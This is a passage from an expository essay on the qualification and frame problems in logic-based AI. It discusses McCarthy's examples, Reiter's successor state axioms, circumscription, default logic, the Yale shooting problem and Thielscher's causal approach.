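Textbook accounts tend to use a different example, in which a car will not start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith attribute it to McCarthy but give no reference. Thielscher repeats the attribution in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) and *The Qualification Problem* (2001), both times in a footnote that cites only Ginsberg and Smith. The potato does not appear in McCarthy's 1980 paper, and the nearest thing to it in the 1977 paper is what the hawk leaves in the exhaust stack.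 McCarthy may well have used the example in a lecture or in conversation, since Ginsberg and Smith worked in the same department at Stanford.

Ginsberg and Smith also point out that the potato's effect is uncertain. Turning the key might do nothing, or the engine might blow the potato out, and a potato in a nozzle of the space shuttle would surely not prevent a launch. Someone can therefore think of the potato and still not know whether "no potato in the tailpipe" belongs on the list of conditions.

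### Impractical or impossible

These writers differ in how strongly they state the difficulty. In 1969, excluding each obstacle was described as "impractical". In 1977 McCarthy wrote that "we are not willing to delimit in advance" the circumstances that may prevent the use of a boat, which sounds more like a choice than an inability. In 1996 Thielscher called it "difficult if not impossible" even to think of every obstacle beforehand, and in 2001 he called it usually impossible to list them all. Both times he cites McCarthy's 1977 paper, but its passage on the qualification problem contains no such claim. The closest it comes is a reference to "some other event that no-one has previously thought of".

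Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties: the language may be unable to express all the qualifications, the list of qualifications may be too long to write down, or it may be too long to check before every action. They set aside the first and work on the other two.

There is a good argument that checking the conditions for an action cannot give certainty. As Thielscher observes, a driver who has looked into the tailpipe still has to walk round to the door and sit down, and somebody could block the pipe in the meantime. Thielscher's 1996 paper imagines a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder", an idea from the computer scientist Erik Sandewall. But the argument applies even if the driver has a complete list of conditions, because the driver still cannot be sure that a listed condition, such as "the tailpipe is clear", will hold when the key turns. The argument therefore limits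 what anyone can guarantee about an action, but has no bearing on whether the conditions can be listed.

The examples support the claim that writing a complete list of conditions is impractical. McCarthy and Hayes found seven gaps in two simple rules without apparent effort, and their readers can easily find an eighth. This is good evidence that short lists of conditions for everyday actions are nearly always incomplete, but it does not show that every possible list is incomplete.

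Euclid proved that no finite list contains all the prime numbers. The product of the listed primes, plus one, has at least one prime factor, and that factor cannot be on the list because dividing by any listed prime leaves a remainder of one. This method finds a missing prime for any finite list. McCarthy has no such method for finding a missing condition on the use of a boat. His stories show only that the solver has so far always thought of another one. "Someone can always add one more" is therefore an observation about inventive people, and although it may be true of every list anyone will ever write, the stories do not prove it.

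Some of the additions are also weaker than they look. After the potato, a critic could name a turnip, a tennis ball, a sock and endless other objects, but the single condition that the exhaust is clear covers them all.

Other additions are not real obstacles. Sea monsters don't exist, so a list of conditions for crossing an actual river can omit them and still be complete. They are a problem for McCarthy because deduction has to exclude every logically possible obstacle. Facts about the boat before it sets off, such as that it is sound and has its oars, don't entail that it will arrive, just as the house buyer's five facts didn't entail that there was no sixth key. A rule that connects those facts with arriving may be true, and may even mention everything that matters, but logic alone cannot show that it does. McCarthy conceded the same about premises in 1958.

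The solver moves from missing oars to a sea monster, which may mean that the ordinary obstacles had started to run out. Or perhaps McCarthy chose the monster because it is funny, and the solver could have gone on with fog, a fallen tree and a rower who faints.

One can also complete any list of conditions by adding that nothing else prevents the action. McCarthy uses a condition of this kind and admits that it appears to convey no information. It seems to mean only that one can use a boat unless one can't. The more obstacles a condition covers, the closer it may come to repeating that the action succeeds.

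*The Frame Problem in the 1980s* gives an example that better supports the critic. A model of the gravitational forces in the solar system can predict where the planets will be for hundreds of thousands of years. But an unknown planet-sized body could arrive from outside and spoil the predictions, or people might one day learn to move planets and want to. Anyone who builds a model has to confine it to certain aspects of the world, and the aspects left out may turn out to affect the ones included.

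But an astronomer can state a complete condition in one line. If Newton's mechanics is right, the predictions hold as long as the only forces on the planets are the gravity of the bodies in the model. That rules out both the visiting planet and the human engineers, because neither could change an orbit without exerting a force. Unlike "nothing prevents it", this condition is about forces, not about whether the predictions come true. Nobody can write such a condition for a boat, because there is no comparable theory of everything that can be wrong with one. Even for the planets, though, the equations cannot show that the condition will hold for the next hundred thousand years.

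## Effects and relevance: the frame problem

Suppose none of the seven accidents in the telephone example happens. The book is intact, the system works, and q is at home and well. McCarthy and Hayes still could not prove from their original rules that p gets through to q.

In the plan's first step, p looks up the number in situation s0, which leads to situation s1. In the second, p dials in s1. The rule for dialling requires p to have a telephone and q to be at home in s1, but the premises establish these facts only for s0. A fluent takes a situation as an argument, so has(p, Telephone, s0) and has(p, Telephone, s1) are separate sentences, and the first does not entail the second. The premises therefore have a model in which p no longer has the telephone after looking up the number.

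McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by strengthening the rule for looking up a number. The new rule also implies that, after p has looked up the number, q is still in the same place and p still has everything p had before. These additions describe non-effects, things that looking up a number does not change. McCarthy and Hayes called the additions "quite ad hoc". The additions are also not strictly true, since q may be leaving by the front door.

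### Counting what stays the same

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem, Murray Shanahan gives an example with only two actions. Painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden.

| Situation | What follows about A | What does not follow |
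|---|---|---|
| Before painting | Red, in the house (given) | |
| After painting | Blue | Where A is |
| After moving | In the garden | What colour A is |

Anyone would expect A to end up blue and in the garden, but only the position follows from the two rules, because they allow moving an object to change its colour. The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which are sentences about what an action leaves unchanged. For example, an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, and it keeps its position when someone paints it. This plan needs only the axiom about colour, but the one about position would matter if someone moved A before painting it.

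McCarthy and Hayes reckoned that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write mn frame axioms, which are sentences saying that an action leaves a fluent unchanged. For 100 actions and 200 fluents, that is up to 20,000. If each action changes three fluents, 300 action-fluent pairs need an effect rule and the other 19,700 need a frame axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their lecture slides *Actions*, count about twice as many, because they use one axiom to keep a true fluent true and another to keep a false one false. They point out that opening a door, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada all leave an object's colour unchanged.

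Some frame axioms also need conditions. Dropping one object leaves another unbroken, but it leaves the dropped object unbroken only if that object isn't fragile.

McCarthy and Hayes drew one possible solution from programming. When a line of a program gives the variable "location" a new value, every other variable keeps its old one without the programmer having to say so. They suggested attaching a number of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes, on the presumption that the others stay the same. The designers of a programming language can guarantee this because they decide what an assignment does, but nobody can decide what else changes when people move a wardrobe.

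The common-sense law of inertia is the presumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Its exceptions are open-ended. For example, moving an object usually doesn't change its colour, but it does if the object ends up in a pot of paint. Many researchers therefore turned to non-monotonic reasoning, which raised new difficulties. In one, the Yale shooting problem, a natural formalisation of a short story about a gun gives the wrong prediction. In 1991 Reiter published a solution to the frame problem that uses only classical logic.

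### One axiom for each fluent

Brachman and Levesque work through Reiter's solution with the fluent Broken. They write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. The person building the database first writes down every known cause of change. A fragile object breaks if a robot drops it, any object breaks if a bomb explodes next to it, and an object is unbroken once a robot has repaired it.

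The next step is to gather the causes of breaking into one condition, P, and the causes of mending into another, N. P(x, a, s) is true if a is the action of dropping x and x is fragile, or if a is the explosion of a bomb that is next to x in situation s. N(x, a, s) is true if a is the action of repairing x. The three rules then become two:

P(x, a, s) → Broken(x, do(a, s))

N(x, a, s) → ¬Broken(x, do(a, s))

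So far this only rearranges what the three rules already implied. Now comes the completeness assumption, that P and N cover all the ways in which an action can change whether something is broken. In logic it takes two sentences:

¬Broken(x, s) ∧ Broken(x, do(a, s)) → P(x, a, s)

Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬Broken(x, do(a, s)) → N(x, a, s)

Explanation closure axioms limit the possible explanations of a change. For example, if a vase was whole and is now in pieces, then someone dropped it or a bomb went off beside it. Lenhart Schubert had already used such axioms to address the frame problem in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*. They are frame axioms in another form, since the example is equivalent to the statement that a whole vase stays whole unless someone drops it or a bomb goes off beside it.

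Finally, the causes and the closure axioms combine into a single successor state axiom:

Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ P(x, a, s) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

An object is broken after an action if and only if the action broke it, or it was broken already and the action did not mend it. This rule requires that no action both breaks and mends the same object. It also requires the unique names assumption for actions, so that "paint" and "drop" name different actions.

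Suppose a robot paints a vase. Painting is not dropping, exploding or repairing, so P and N are both false, and the vase is broken afterwards if and only if it was broken before. The same axiom covers opening a door and electing a Prime Minister, because it applies to any action a. For a sequence in which a robot picks up A and B, drops B, repairs B and then drops A, the axiom also implies that B ends up unbroken, because repairing B mends it and dropping A does not break it.

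The result is one successor state axiom for each fluent and one axiom for each action about when it is possible. With 100 actions and 200 fluents, there are 300 axioms instead of up to 20,000, plus the statements that the actions are distinct, which a program can generate. The length of a successor state axiom depends on how many actions can change its fluent, so these axioms are not very long if few actions affect each fluent.

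Clark's completed database relied on the same step, turning a list of sufficient conditions into an "if and only if" definition. Schubert, in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, calls Reiter's version the Generalized Completeness Assumption and says the method is for cases where the known effects cover every way a change can happen.

The list about breaking leaves out hammers, so it is not such a case. If the database also has an action of hitting an object with a hammer, the successor state axiom entails that a whole vase is still whole after a robot hits it. Without the completeness assumption, the database would not entail whether the vase is still whole. Someone writing frame axioms by hand would have to write "hitting a vase with a hammer does not break it" and would probably notice that this is false. Reiter's method makes it unnecessary to write such sentences, so nobody gets the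 chance to read them and notice the mistake.

Adding a rule that hammers break fragile things does not solve the problem, because the new rule contradicts the old axiom as soon as a robot hits an unbroken, fragile vase. Someone then has to rewrite the axiom. The formalism also assumes that every change results from a named action, so it cannot represent the effects of a gust of wind unless someone has defined the wind as an action. Schubert thought the lack of a uniform strategy for deciding which agents can affect which fluents might ultimately limit explanation closure.

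### Possible if and only if

Reiter's treatment of preconditions is similar. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, and Brachman and Levesque give this axiom for repairing an object:

Poss(repair(r, x), s) ↔ HasGlue(r, s) ∧ Broken(x, s)

The "only if" half means that a robot can't repair an object without glue, or one that isn't broken. This is an ordinary list of requirements, and it can be true even if it is incomplete. The "if" half means that glue and a broken object are enough. This closes the list of qualifications, so dried-up glue or a jammed arm makes it false. A planning program still needs the "if" half, because it could never prove from requirements alone that any repair was possible.

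Thielscher shows what happens when a list closed in this way is too short. Under an axiom for toy blocks, a robot can move a block if and only if the block is clear, it is where the robot assumes it is, and the destination is clear and distinct from both the block and its present place. A robot called Robbie tries to move block B9 from the table onto block B34. All the listed conditions hold, but the move is impossible, perhaps because B9 is stuck to the table or Robbie is low on energy. This observation contradicts the axiom. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every sentence. After an unexpected failure, when a robot most needs to reason sensibly, a program that accepts both the axiom and the observation can therefore prove that B9 moved, that it didn't, and anything else.

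### Deriving preconditions from constraints

An engineer can sometimes find preconditions without thinking of them one at a time. Ginsberg and Smith had proposed deriving obstacles from general constraints, and Lin and Reiter gave a procedure for this in *State Constraints Revisited* (1994). McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, applies the procedure to a simplified feedwater system in a power plant. Water reaches a part called the header from a pump or by manual filling. One constraint is that the pump and manual filling are never on together. The engineer has also specified that nobody can turn on manual filling while the alarm is on.

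The procedure asks what must be true before an action for the constraint to hold after it. (Logicians call this working backwards "regression".) After someone turns on the manual filling, it is on, so the pump must be off. Turning on the manual filling does not affect the pump, so the pump must have been off beforehand. The same reasoning applies the other way round, and the procedure produces two axioms:

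Poss(turn_on_manual_filling, s) ↔ ¬On(alarm, s) ∧ ¬On(pump, s)

Poss(turn_on_pump, s) ↔ ¬Manual_filling(s)

Nobody had to write either condition about the other water source, but the derivation can use only the constraints that somebody has supplied. If a frozen inlet also keeps the pump from starting, and no constraint covers this, the second axiom still implies that the pump can be turned on. The "if" half is again an assumption. Lin and Reiter's method also needs a domain closure axiom for actions, which means that the named actions are the only ones.

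Constraints can also describe indirect effects. In the feedwater system, one constraint is that water enters the header if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on. Suppose someone turns on the pump. Water may start to enter the header, but the constraint would also hold if the power supply or the pump developed a fault at that moment and no water came. Each of these three outcomes involves only one further change, so minimizing the number of changes doesn't rule out any of them.

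McIlraith chooses the first by reading the arrow in the constraint as causal. A pump that is on brings in water, but a lack of water does not break the pump. McIlraith then assumes that the written effects and constraints describe every way, direct or indirect, in which an action can make a fluent true or false, and from this builds successor state axioms as Reiter did. The method does not work where causes run in a circle, as they do in a machine with feedback loops.

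Someone must first sort the constraints into those that describe effects and those that restrict actions. McIlraith (1997), in *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, reports no provably correct method for automating this, only guidelines from experience. Constraints written with an arrow usually describe effects, and those of the form "not both" usually restrict actions. But the form isn't conclusive, because "not both A and B" is logically equivalent to "if A, then not B". Someone who read the constraint on the two water sources as causal might conclude that turning on the pump stops the manual filling, when in fact the pump can't be turned on during manual filling.

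McIlraith acknowledges that the completeness assumption may not hold everywhere, but considers it reasonable for industrial machines, which have a fixed number of components and a controlled environment. This is a good defence, since a power plant has drawings and a parts list, and its owners control who enters. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) goes further and includes sets of atoms, objects, actions and constraints in its definition of a planning problem. These sets are then complete by definition, although they may not match the place where the plan is carried out.

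Thielscher objects that deriving preconditions from constraints does not address McCarthy's qualification problem at all. A planner must still prove a derived precondition before acting, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions that people take for granted, such as an unblocked tailpipe.

### Robots that think too little or too much

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world". A later essay, *Cognitive Wheels*, contains Dennett's story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling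 out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still adding irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore.

A constraint that things on a wagon move with it would have saved the first robot. With Reiter's axioms, the second could have proved in a single step that the walls would not change. But it would still have had no reason to consider the bomb instead of the walls, and it could have proved just as easily that endless other facts would stay the same.

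Shanahan illustrates the difficulty with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot's database contains sentences about the cup, the teapot, the temperature, the date and much else. Moving the cup changes its location and that of any spoon in it, but not the temperature. A simple robot could check every sentence after every movement, but a robot whose database held as much as a person knows would have far too many to check.

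The computer scientist Drew McDermott called the usual remedy the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the entries for whatever the action is known to affect and leaves the rest alone, without checking them. STRIPS, an early planning program, worked this way. If the robot has a million facts stored and taking the cup changes two of them, the program makes only two changes. This handles the problem of computing time very well, but it doesn't ensure that the two changes are the right ones. If the program doesn't update the entry for the spoon, the robot will still have the spoon's old location stored.

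The philosopher Jerry Fodor therefore asked how the robot could know that it had revised everything it needed to, and compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that restricting the robot to relevant facts would not solve the problem because anything could be relevant, as in science, where no limit is set in advance on which facts may bear on a theory. A letter on the hall table normally has nothing to do with making tea, but it does if it is a notice from the water company that the supply will be off from ten o'clock.

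Fodor's claim is plausible if it means that almost any fact would matter in some circumstances, but that doesn't mean a robot has to examine every fact each time it makes tea. Shanahan considers the reply that a search engine with billions of pages to draw on can find the ones that mention both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. A process can therefore have access to everything without reading everything. But the search engine's user supplies the two words. Fodor's puzzle is how a reasoner comes to think of bananas and mandolins in the first place, or of the water company when making tea.

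One could try to write rules about what is relevant. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. Such rules depend on the context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that they lead to a regress. To apply them, the robot has to recognise which context it is in, and it can do that only from features it has picked out as relevant. A cloth on the worktop might be a sign of cleaning, or somebody may have left it there after drying the cups. To decide whether the cloth is relevant, the robot needs a wider context, which it has to recognise in the same way.

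The regress stops if there is a context the machine doesn't have to recognise. A designer can arrange this by building a robot that only makes tea. Chess programs avoided the regress in a similar way, since the facts that could matter in a game of chess are fixed beforehand. Dreyfus would reply that people cope with an open-ended range of contexts and that success in narrow ones doesn't explain how. This seems right about people, but it isn't an objection to a machine whose owners can keep it in one context. Some researchers expect the regress to end even in the general case, though the argument doesn't establish where.

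### Stopping early

People make mistakes of this kind too. A novice at chess may fail to foresee the consequences of a move even though all the information needed is on the board. McDermott and others concluded that a robot need not meet a standard that people don't meet. On this view, which philosophers call bounded rationality, a reasonable agent with limited time stops thinking at some point and acts, and sometimes it stops too soon.

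Fodor replies that this does not explain how to choose the stopping point. A rule such as "consider the twenty most relevant facts" presupposes a way of ranking facts by relevance. His objection has some force, because people stop at sensible places much more often than they would by chance, and bounded rationality alone does not explain why. But if McDermott is right that nobody can be sure of having considered everything relevant, a robot is not irrational for lacking that assurance. His point does not help someone who wants the assurance itself and not just a reasonable decision.

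Shanahan judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Researchers had to extend the early solutions to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and several workable formalisms now exist. Shanahan does not say the same of the philosophers' question. Fodor doubted even the law of inertia, arguing that whether most things stay the same depends on which predicates one counts.

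### Where the list of causes comes from

A logician can deal with the spoon by writing a better successor state axiom. After any action, a thing is in a given place if and only if the action moved it or its container there, or it was already there and the action moved neither it nor its container away. The spoon now moves with the cup. But a saucer stuck to the bottom of the cup is not inside it, so the axiom implies that the saucer is still in the cupboard. The logician can add "or something stuck to it", and the new axiom will be just as short and easy to use.

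Brachman and Levesque consider the technical problem solved if there is a systematic way to generate the frame axioms once someone has written down all the effects. Reiter's method does this. The saucer example doesn't count against it, because whoever wrote the axiom had not listed every effect. Fodor and Dreyfus question whether anyone could know that their list was complete. For the feedwater system, the engineers can point to its fixed set of components and controlled environment as evidence. A kitchen has neither, since anyone can walk in and put something down.

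## Acting without a finished list: circumscription and default reasoning

People fill a kettle and switch it on without a complete list of what could go wrong, because they assume nothing will go wrong unless they know of something that might. McCarthy thought a program could work the same way. It would plan as if the only obstacles were those that follow from the facts it has, and change the plan if new facts implied another, so nobody would have to finish the list of obstacles.

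Classical logic cannot express this assumption because it is monotonic. If a set of premises entails that nothing prevents the kettle from boiling, it still entails this when the premise that the fuse has blown is added. McCarthy argued that adding sentences or an ordinary inference rule would not help, since any proof from the original premises is also a proof from the larger set. The conclusion has to depend on what the premises leave out as well as what they contain.

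Philosophers had already studied such reasoning, which they call defeasible. If something looks red, people have a reason to believe that it is red, but they give up the belief if they find out that a red lamp is shining on it. According to the philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, researchers in artificial intelligence rediscovered the idea around 1980 while trying to solve the frame problem, without knowing this literature.

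### Circumscription

McCarthy's rule, circumscription, starts from a collection of facts and a predicate. It yields the conjecture that the predicate applies only to the things it must apply to, given those facts. Let A(P) stand for the facts, which contain the predicate P, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with Φ written wherever P was. Circumscribing P gives:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

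This is a schema, so any expression for a property can replace Φ. In words, if Φ fits all the facts given about P, and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P has Φ. So no property narrower than P fits the facts.

The house buyer's five keys illustrate the schema. Let P(x) mean that x fits the door, so that the facts are P(K1) to P(K5), and let Φ(x) mean that x is one of these five keys. A(Φ) then states that each of the five keys is one of the five, which is trivially true. The second condition, that each of the five fits the door, is true by the facts. The schema therefore yields the closing statement that anything that fits the door is one of the five. If the buyer finds a sixth key that fits, A(Φ) also requires the sixth key to be one of the five, which is false, so the closing statement no longer follows.

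McCarthy also explained the rule in terms of models. One model is smaller than another with respect to P if two conditions hold. The models must contain the same things and agree on everything except P, and P must apply in the smaller model only to things it applies to in the larger, but not to all of them. A model of the facts is minimal in P if no other model of the facts is smaller. McCarthy proved that whatever follows from circumscribing P is true in every minimal model. If an instance of the schema failed in a minimal model, some Φ would fit the facts and apply only to things with P, but not to all of them. Replacing P with Φ would then give a smaller model, so the first would not be minimal.

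A house where twenty-one keys fit the door is a model of the buyer's five facts, but it isn't minimal, because there is a smaller model in which the same twenty-one keys exist and only five fit. Circumscription rules out the other sixteen even if they have no names, whereas the closed-world rule denies only that named keys fit.

In 1985 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz showed that circumscribing all of a database's predicates together gives the same answers as the closed-world assumption if the database names everything there is, different names stand for different things, and the database's closed-world completion is consistent. Under these conditions, minimising all the predicates together leaves only one minimal model, in which only the entailed atoms are true.

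The two rules give different results for sentences such as P(a) ∨ P(b), which here means that a or b has a key to the gym. The closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction, while circumscription leads to the conclusion that only a or only b has a key. McCarthy credits Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes with suggesting the condition ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)), without which circumscription would also lead to a contradiction here. The conclusion still goes further than the evidence, since the school may have given each of them a key.

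### Four ways to stop a block

To apply circumscription to obstacles, McCarthy treats them as things that a predicate can apply to. One axiom about toy blocks states that a move succeeds unless something prevents it:

∀x ∀y ∀s (∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)))

If nothing z prevents moving x onto y in situation s, then x is on y afterwards. Three more axioms list what may prevent a move:

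- If x or y is not a block, NONBLOCK prevents it.
- If x or y has something on top of it, COVERED prevents it.
- If x is too heavy, the weight of x prevents it.

In situation s0 block A is on block B, and a program wants to move A onto block C. These axioms state when something prevents a move and never that nothing does, so ordinary deduction can't show that the move will work. The program therefore circumscribes "z prevents the move of A onto C in s0" in the three axioms. Since it hopes to show that there are no obstacles, it chooses a Φ that applies to nothing. Each axiom of the form "if such-and-such, then Φ applies to COVERED" is then true only if such-and-such is false, and the schema reduces to this:

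isblock(A) ∧ isblock(C) ∧ clear(A, s0) ∧ clear(C, s0) ∧ ¬tooheavy(A) → ∀z ¬prevents(z, move(A, C), s0)

The program still has to establish the five conditions on the left. Its given facts include that A and C are blocks. Its only fact about "on" is that A is on B, so it circumscribes "on" and concludes that nothing is on A or C. If it has no information about A's weight, it can conjecture that A is not too heavy, assuming the facts would show it if A were. The plan to move A may therefore depend on three conjectures: that there is no fourth kind of obstacle, that no block is in the way, and that A is light enough.

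Now suppose that someone adds a fourth obstacle:

∀x ∀y ∀s (glued(x, s) → prevents(GLUE, move(x, y), s))

If the program is also told that A is glued down in s0, the facts entail that GLUE prevents the move. Φ must then apply to GLUE, so a Φ that applies to nothing no longer fits the facts. The narrowest choice is now "z is GLUE", and the program can conclude only that glue is the one obstacle. It has to withdraw the conclusion that A will end up on C, but it cannot conclude that the move will fail, because the first axiom describes only moves that nothing prevents.

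The old axioms are all still true and need no rewriting, whereas a new obstacle makes Reiter's "if and only if" axioms about possible actions false. If the program learns the rule about glue but not whether A is glued, it must establish a sixth condition, which it can do with one more conjecture.

McCarthy noted that the truth of the circumscribed formula depends on how well the program has found the relevant statements. If the program overlooks the rule about glue in its database, it will reach the same conclusion as if the rule did not exist. Including irrelevant facts does no harm, so a cautious program could include everything it has. With a large database, however, it would have to find what matters without going through everything, a task Fodor and Dreyfus thought was very hard.

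### Abnormal birds and default rules

McCarthy later put a single predicate, "ab" for abnormal, in place of the separate obstacles. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, the draft of a paper that McCarthy published in 1986, illustrates it with birds:

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)

In one set of axioms, things don't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 1, as birds are. Birds fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 2, as ostriches are, and ostriches don't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 3. A program that makes as few things abnormal as it can will conclude that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. The axioms distinguish aspects because everything is abnormal in some way. An ostrich is abnormal as a flier, but that shouldn't stop anyone from concluding that it has feathers.

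In the earlier version of circumscription, every predicate except the one being minimised stays fixed. The new version lets others vary, and someone has to choose which. In the example, "flies" varies while "bird" and "ostrich" stay fixed. If those could vary too, the program could eliminate every abnormality by inferring that there are no birds. McCarthy acknowledged that some circumscriptions led to the unwanted conclusion that there were no ostriches unless somebody had mentioned one.

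Reiter published a different method, default logic, in 1980. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, explain its rules, which have the form α : Mβ / γ. Anyone who believes α, and finds β consistent with everything else they believe, may believe γ. For example, these two rules state that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

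quaker(x) : M pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

republican(x) : M ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so two sets of beliefs, called extensions, respect the rules, and Nixon is a pacifist in only one of them. Reiter thought a reasoner should choose one extension and reason within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott accept as conclusions only the sentences that belong to every extension, which leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

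McCarthy's *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), a reply to an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott, argues that leaving the question about Nixon open is the right result, because minimising abnormality should settle only the questions it can. If Republicans are normally conservative, and Quakers normally affirm instead of swearing oaths, the same circumscription implies that Nixon, who was both, is conservative and affirms. That seems reasonable for Nixon, whose case is unclear, but a method that also failed to settle clear cases would be much less useful.

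### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped that "ab" would also solve the frame problem. The idea was that a fact f which is true in situation s stays true after an event e, unless f is abnormal with respect to e in s:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))

Making as few things abnormal as possible should then keep most facts unchanged. Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, tested the idea on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots a living person. Besides the rule above, they assumed that loading the gun makes it loaded, and that a shot from a loaded gun kills the person and is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive. No axiom gives an effect of waiting. We would expect the person to die, but the axioms have two minimal models.

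| Situation | Expected model | Unexpected model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| What is abnormal | The person stops being alive when shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Working forwards in time gives the expected model. Nothing requires loading to be abnormal with respect to the person's being alive, so one assumes that it isn't, and the person is still alive afterwards. Likewise, the person is still alive and the gun still loaded after the wait. The shot then kills the person, which is the one abnormality the axioms require.

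Working backwards leads to the other model. If the shot is not abnormal with respect to the person's being alive, the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so the wait must have been abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. This model therefore has an abnormality during the wait instead of one at the shot. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal. Circumscription yields only what is true in both, so it concludes only that the person is either alive or dead after the shot.

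Default logic fails the same way. Hanks and McDermott found this surprising because the Nixon example has two conflicting rules, whereas here the only default is that things are not abnormal. They published a revised version as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

One possible remedy is to prefer models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, a criterion that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham called chronological minimality. It gives the right answer about the gun, but Hanks and McDermott point out that it would be wrong if several years passed before the shot, since it would then be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Lifschitz had meanwhile devised a form of circumscription that could express the preference for late abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott thought this missed the point, because circumscription was supposed to be a simple addition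 to logic that worked for any subject. They argued that if each kind of problem needs its own preference, that preference is the real theory and the logic merely restates it.

In his notes, McCarthy called the problem important but was surprised at such general pessimism on so little evidence. One example could not show that no logic would work, and better axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects, might be enough. Later solutions to the frame problem support McCarthy. Hanks and McDermott were still right that "as few abnormalities as possible" is not what people mean by "nothing unusual happened", since a gun that unloads itself is far stranger than a person who dies of a gunshot.

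### Glue, potatoes and causes

Lifschitz found in 1987 that minimising abnormality gives wrong results for the qualification problem too. Thielscher illustrates this with someone who puts a potato into a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. In the intended model, the potato goes in and the engine fails to start. In a second minimal model, the potato is inexplicably too heavy to lift, so it never reaches the tailpipe and the engine starts. Each model has one abnormality, so minimisation gives no reason to prefer the intended one.

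The robot Robbie fares even worse. Robbie has some glue, and blocks A and B are both clear, with A on the table. Thielscher lists three sensible predictions: Robbie could move A onto B, Robbie could glue A to the table, and Robbie could not move A after gluing it. None of them follows. Gluing A makes it immovable, which the axioms count as an abnormality. A model can avoid that abnormality if something was wrong from the start that made the gluing fail, such as A already being stuck, the gripper being broken or the glue being unusable. Since Robbie cannot move A in some minimal models and cannot glue it in some, a robot that acts only when the action is possible in every minimal model would do nothing.

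Thielscher repairs this by taking causes into account. Whether an action is blocked becomes a fluent, a fact that can change over time. By default, nothing is blocked at the start. After that, an action becomes blocked only if something causes it to be, and it stays blocked until something unblocks it. The potato clogs the pipe, which prevents the engine from starting, so the program accepts this abnormality because it has a cause. Nothing in the story makes the potato heavy, so the program assumes that it isn't. The Yale shooting problem can be diagnosed similarly, since the shot explains the death but nothing explains the gun becoming unloaded. Shoham's preference for late abnormalities also handles the potato, but Thielscher objects that it can't deal with actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

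The repair depends on a list of causes. If the list omits the fact that glue holds blocks down, Robbie will glue A to the table and then conclude that it can lift A. Thielscher allows for such cases with "miraculous disqualifications", which are failures that no known cause explains, even under unusual circumstances. The program assumes one only when it has no better explanation. These failures may also come and go without any change recorded in the program's knowledge, which Thielscher takes as a sign that this knowledge is incomplete. The program can then record an unexplained failure and continue. This improves on an "if and only if" axiom, which the same failure would contradict, but it helps only after the failure has happened.

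Other researchers proposed different repairs. Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation* starts from the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about, and applies this to both the shooting and a block that may fail to move. Charles Elkan presented *On solving the Qualification Problem* at a Stanford symposium in 1995. Kartha's *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (2001) uses a more elaborate form of circumscription to solve the frame and qualification problems together.

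### Constraints instead of defaults

Ginsberg and Smith objected to defaults for a different reason. Somebody still has to write the rules for when an action is disabled, with all their exceptions for joined blocks, even if the program can assume that an action is not disabled unless it has shown otherwise. Their alternative relies on general constraints. The program works out the result of an action as if nothing could block it, then tests that result against the constraints.

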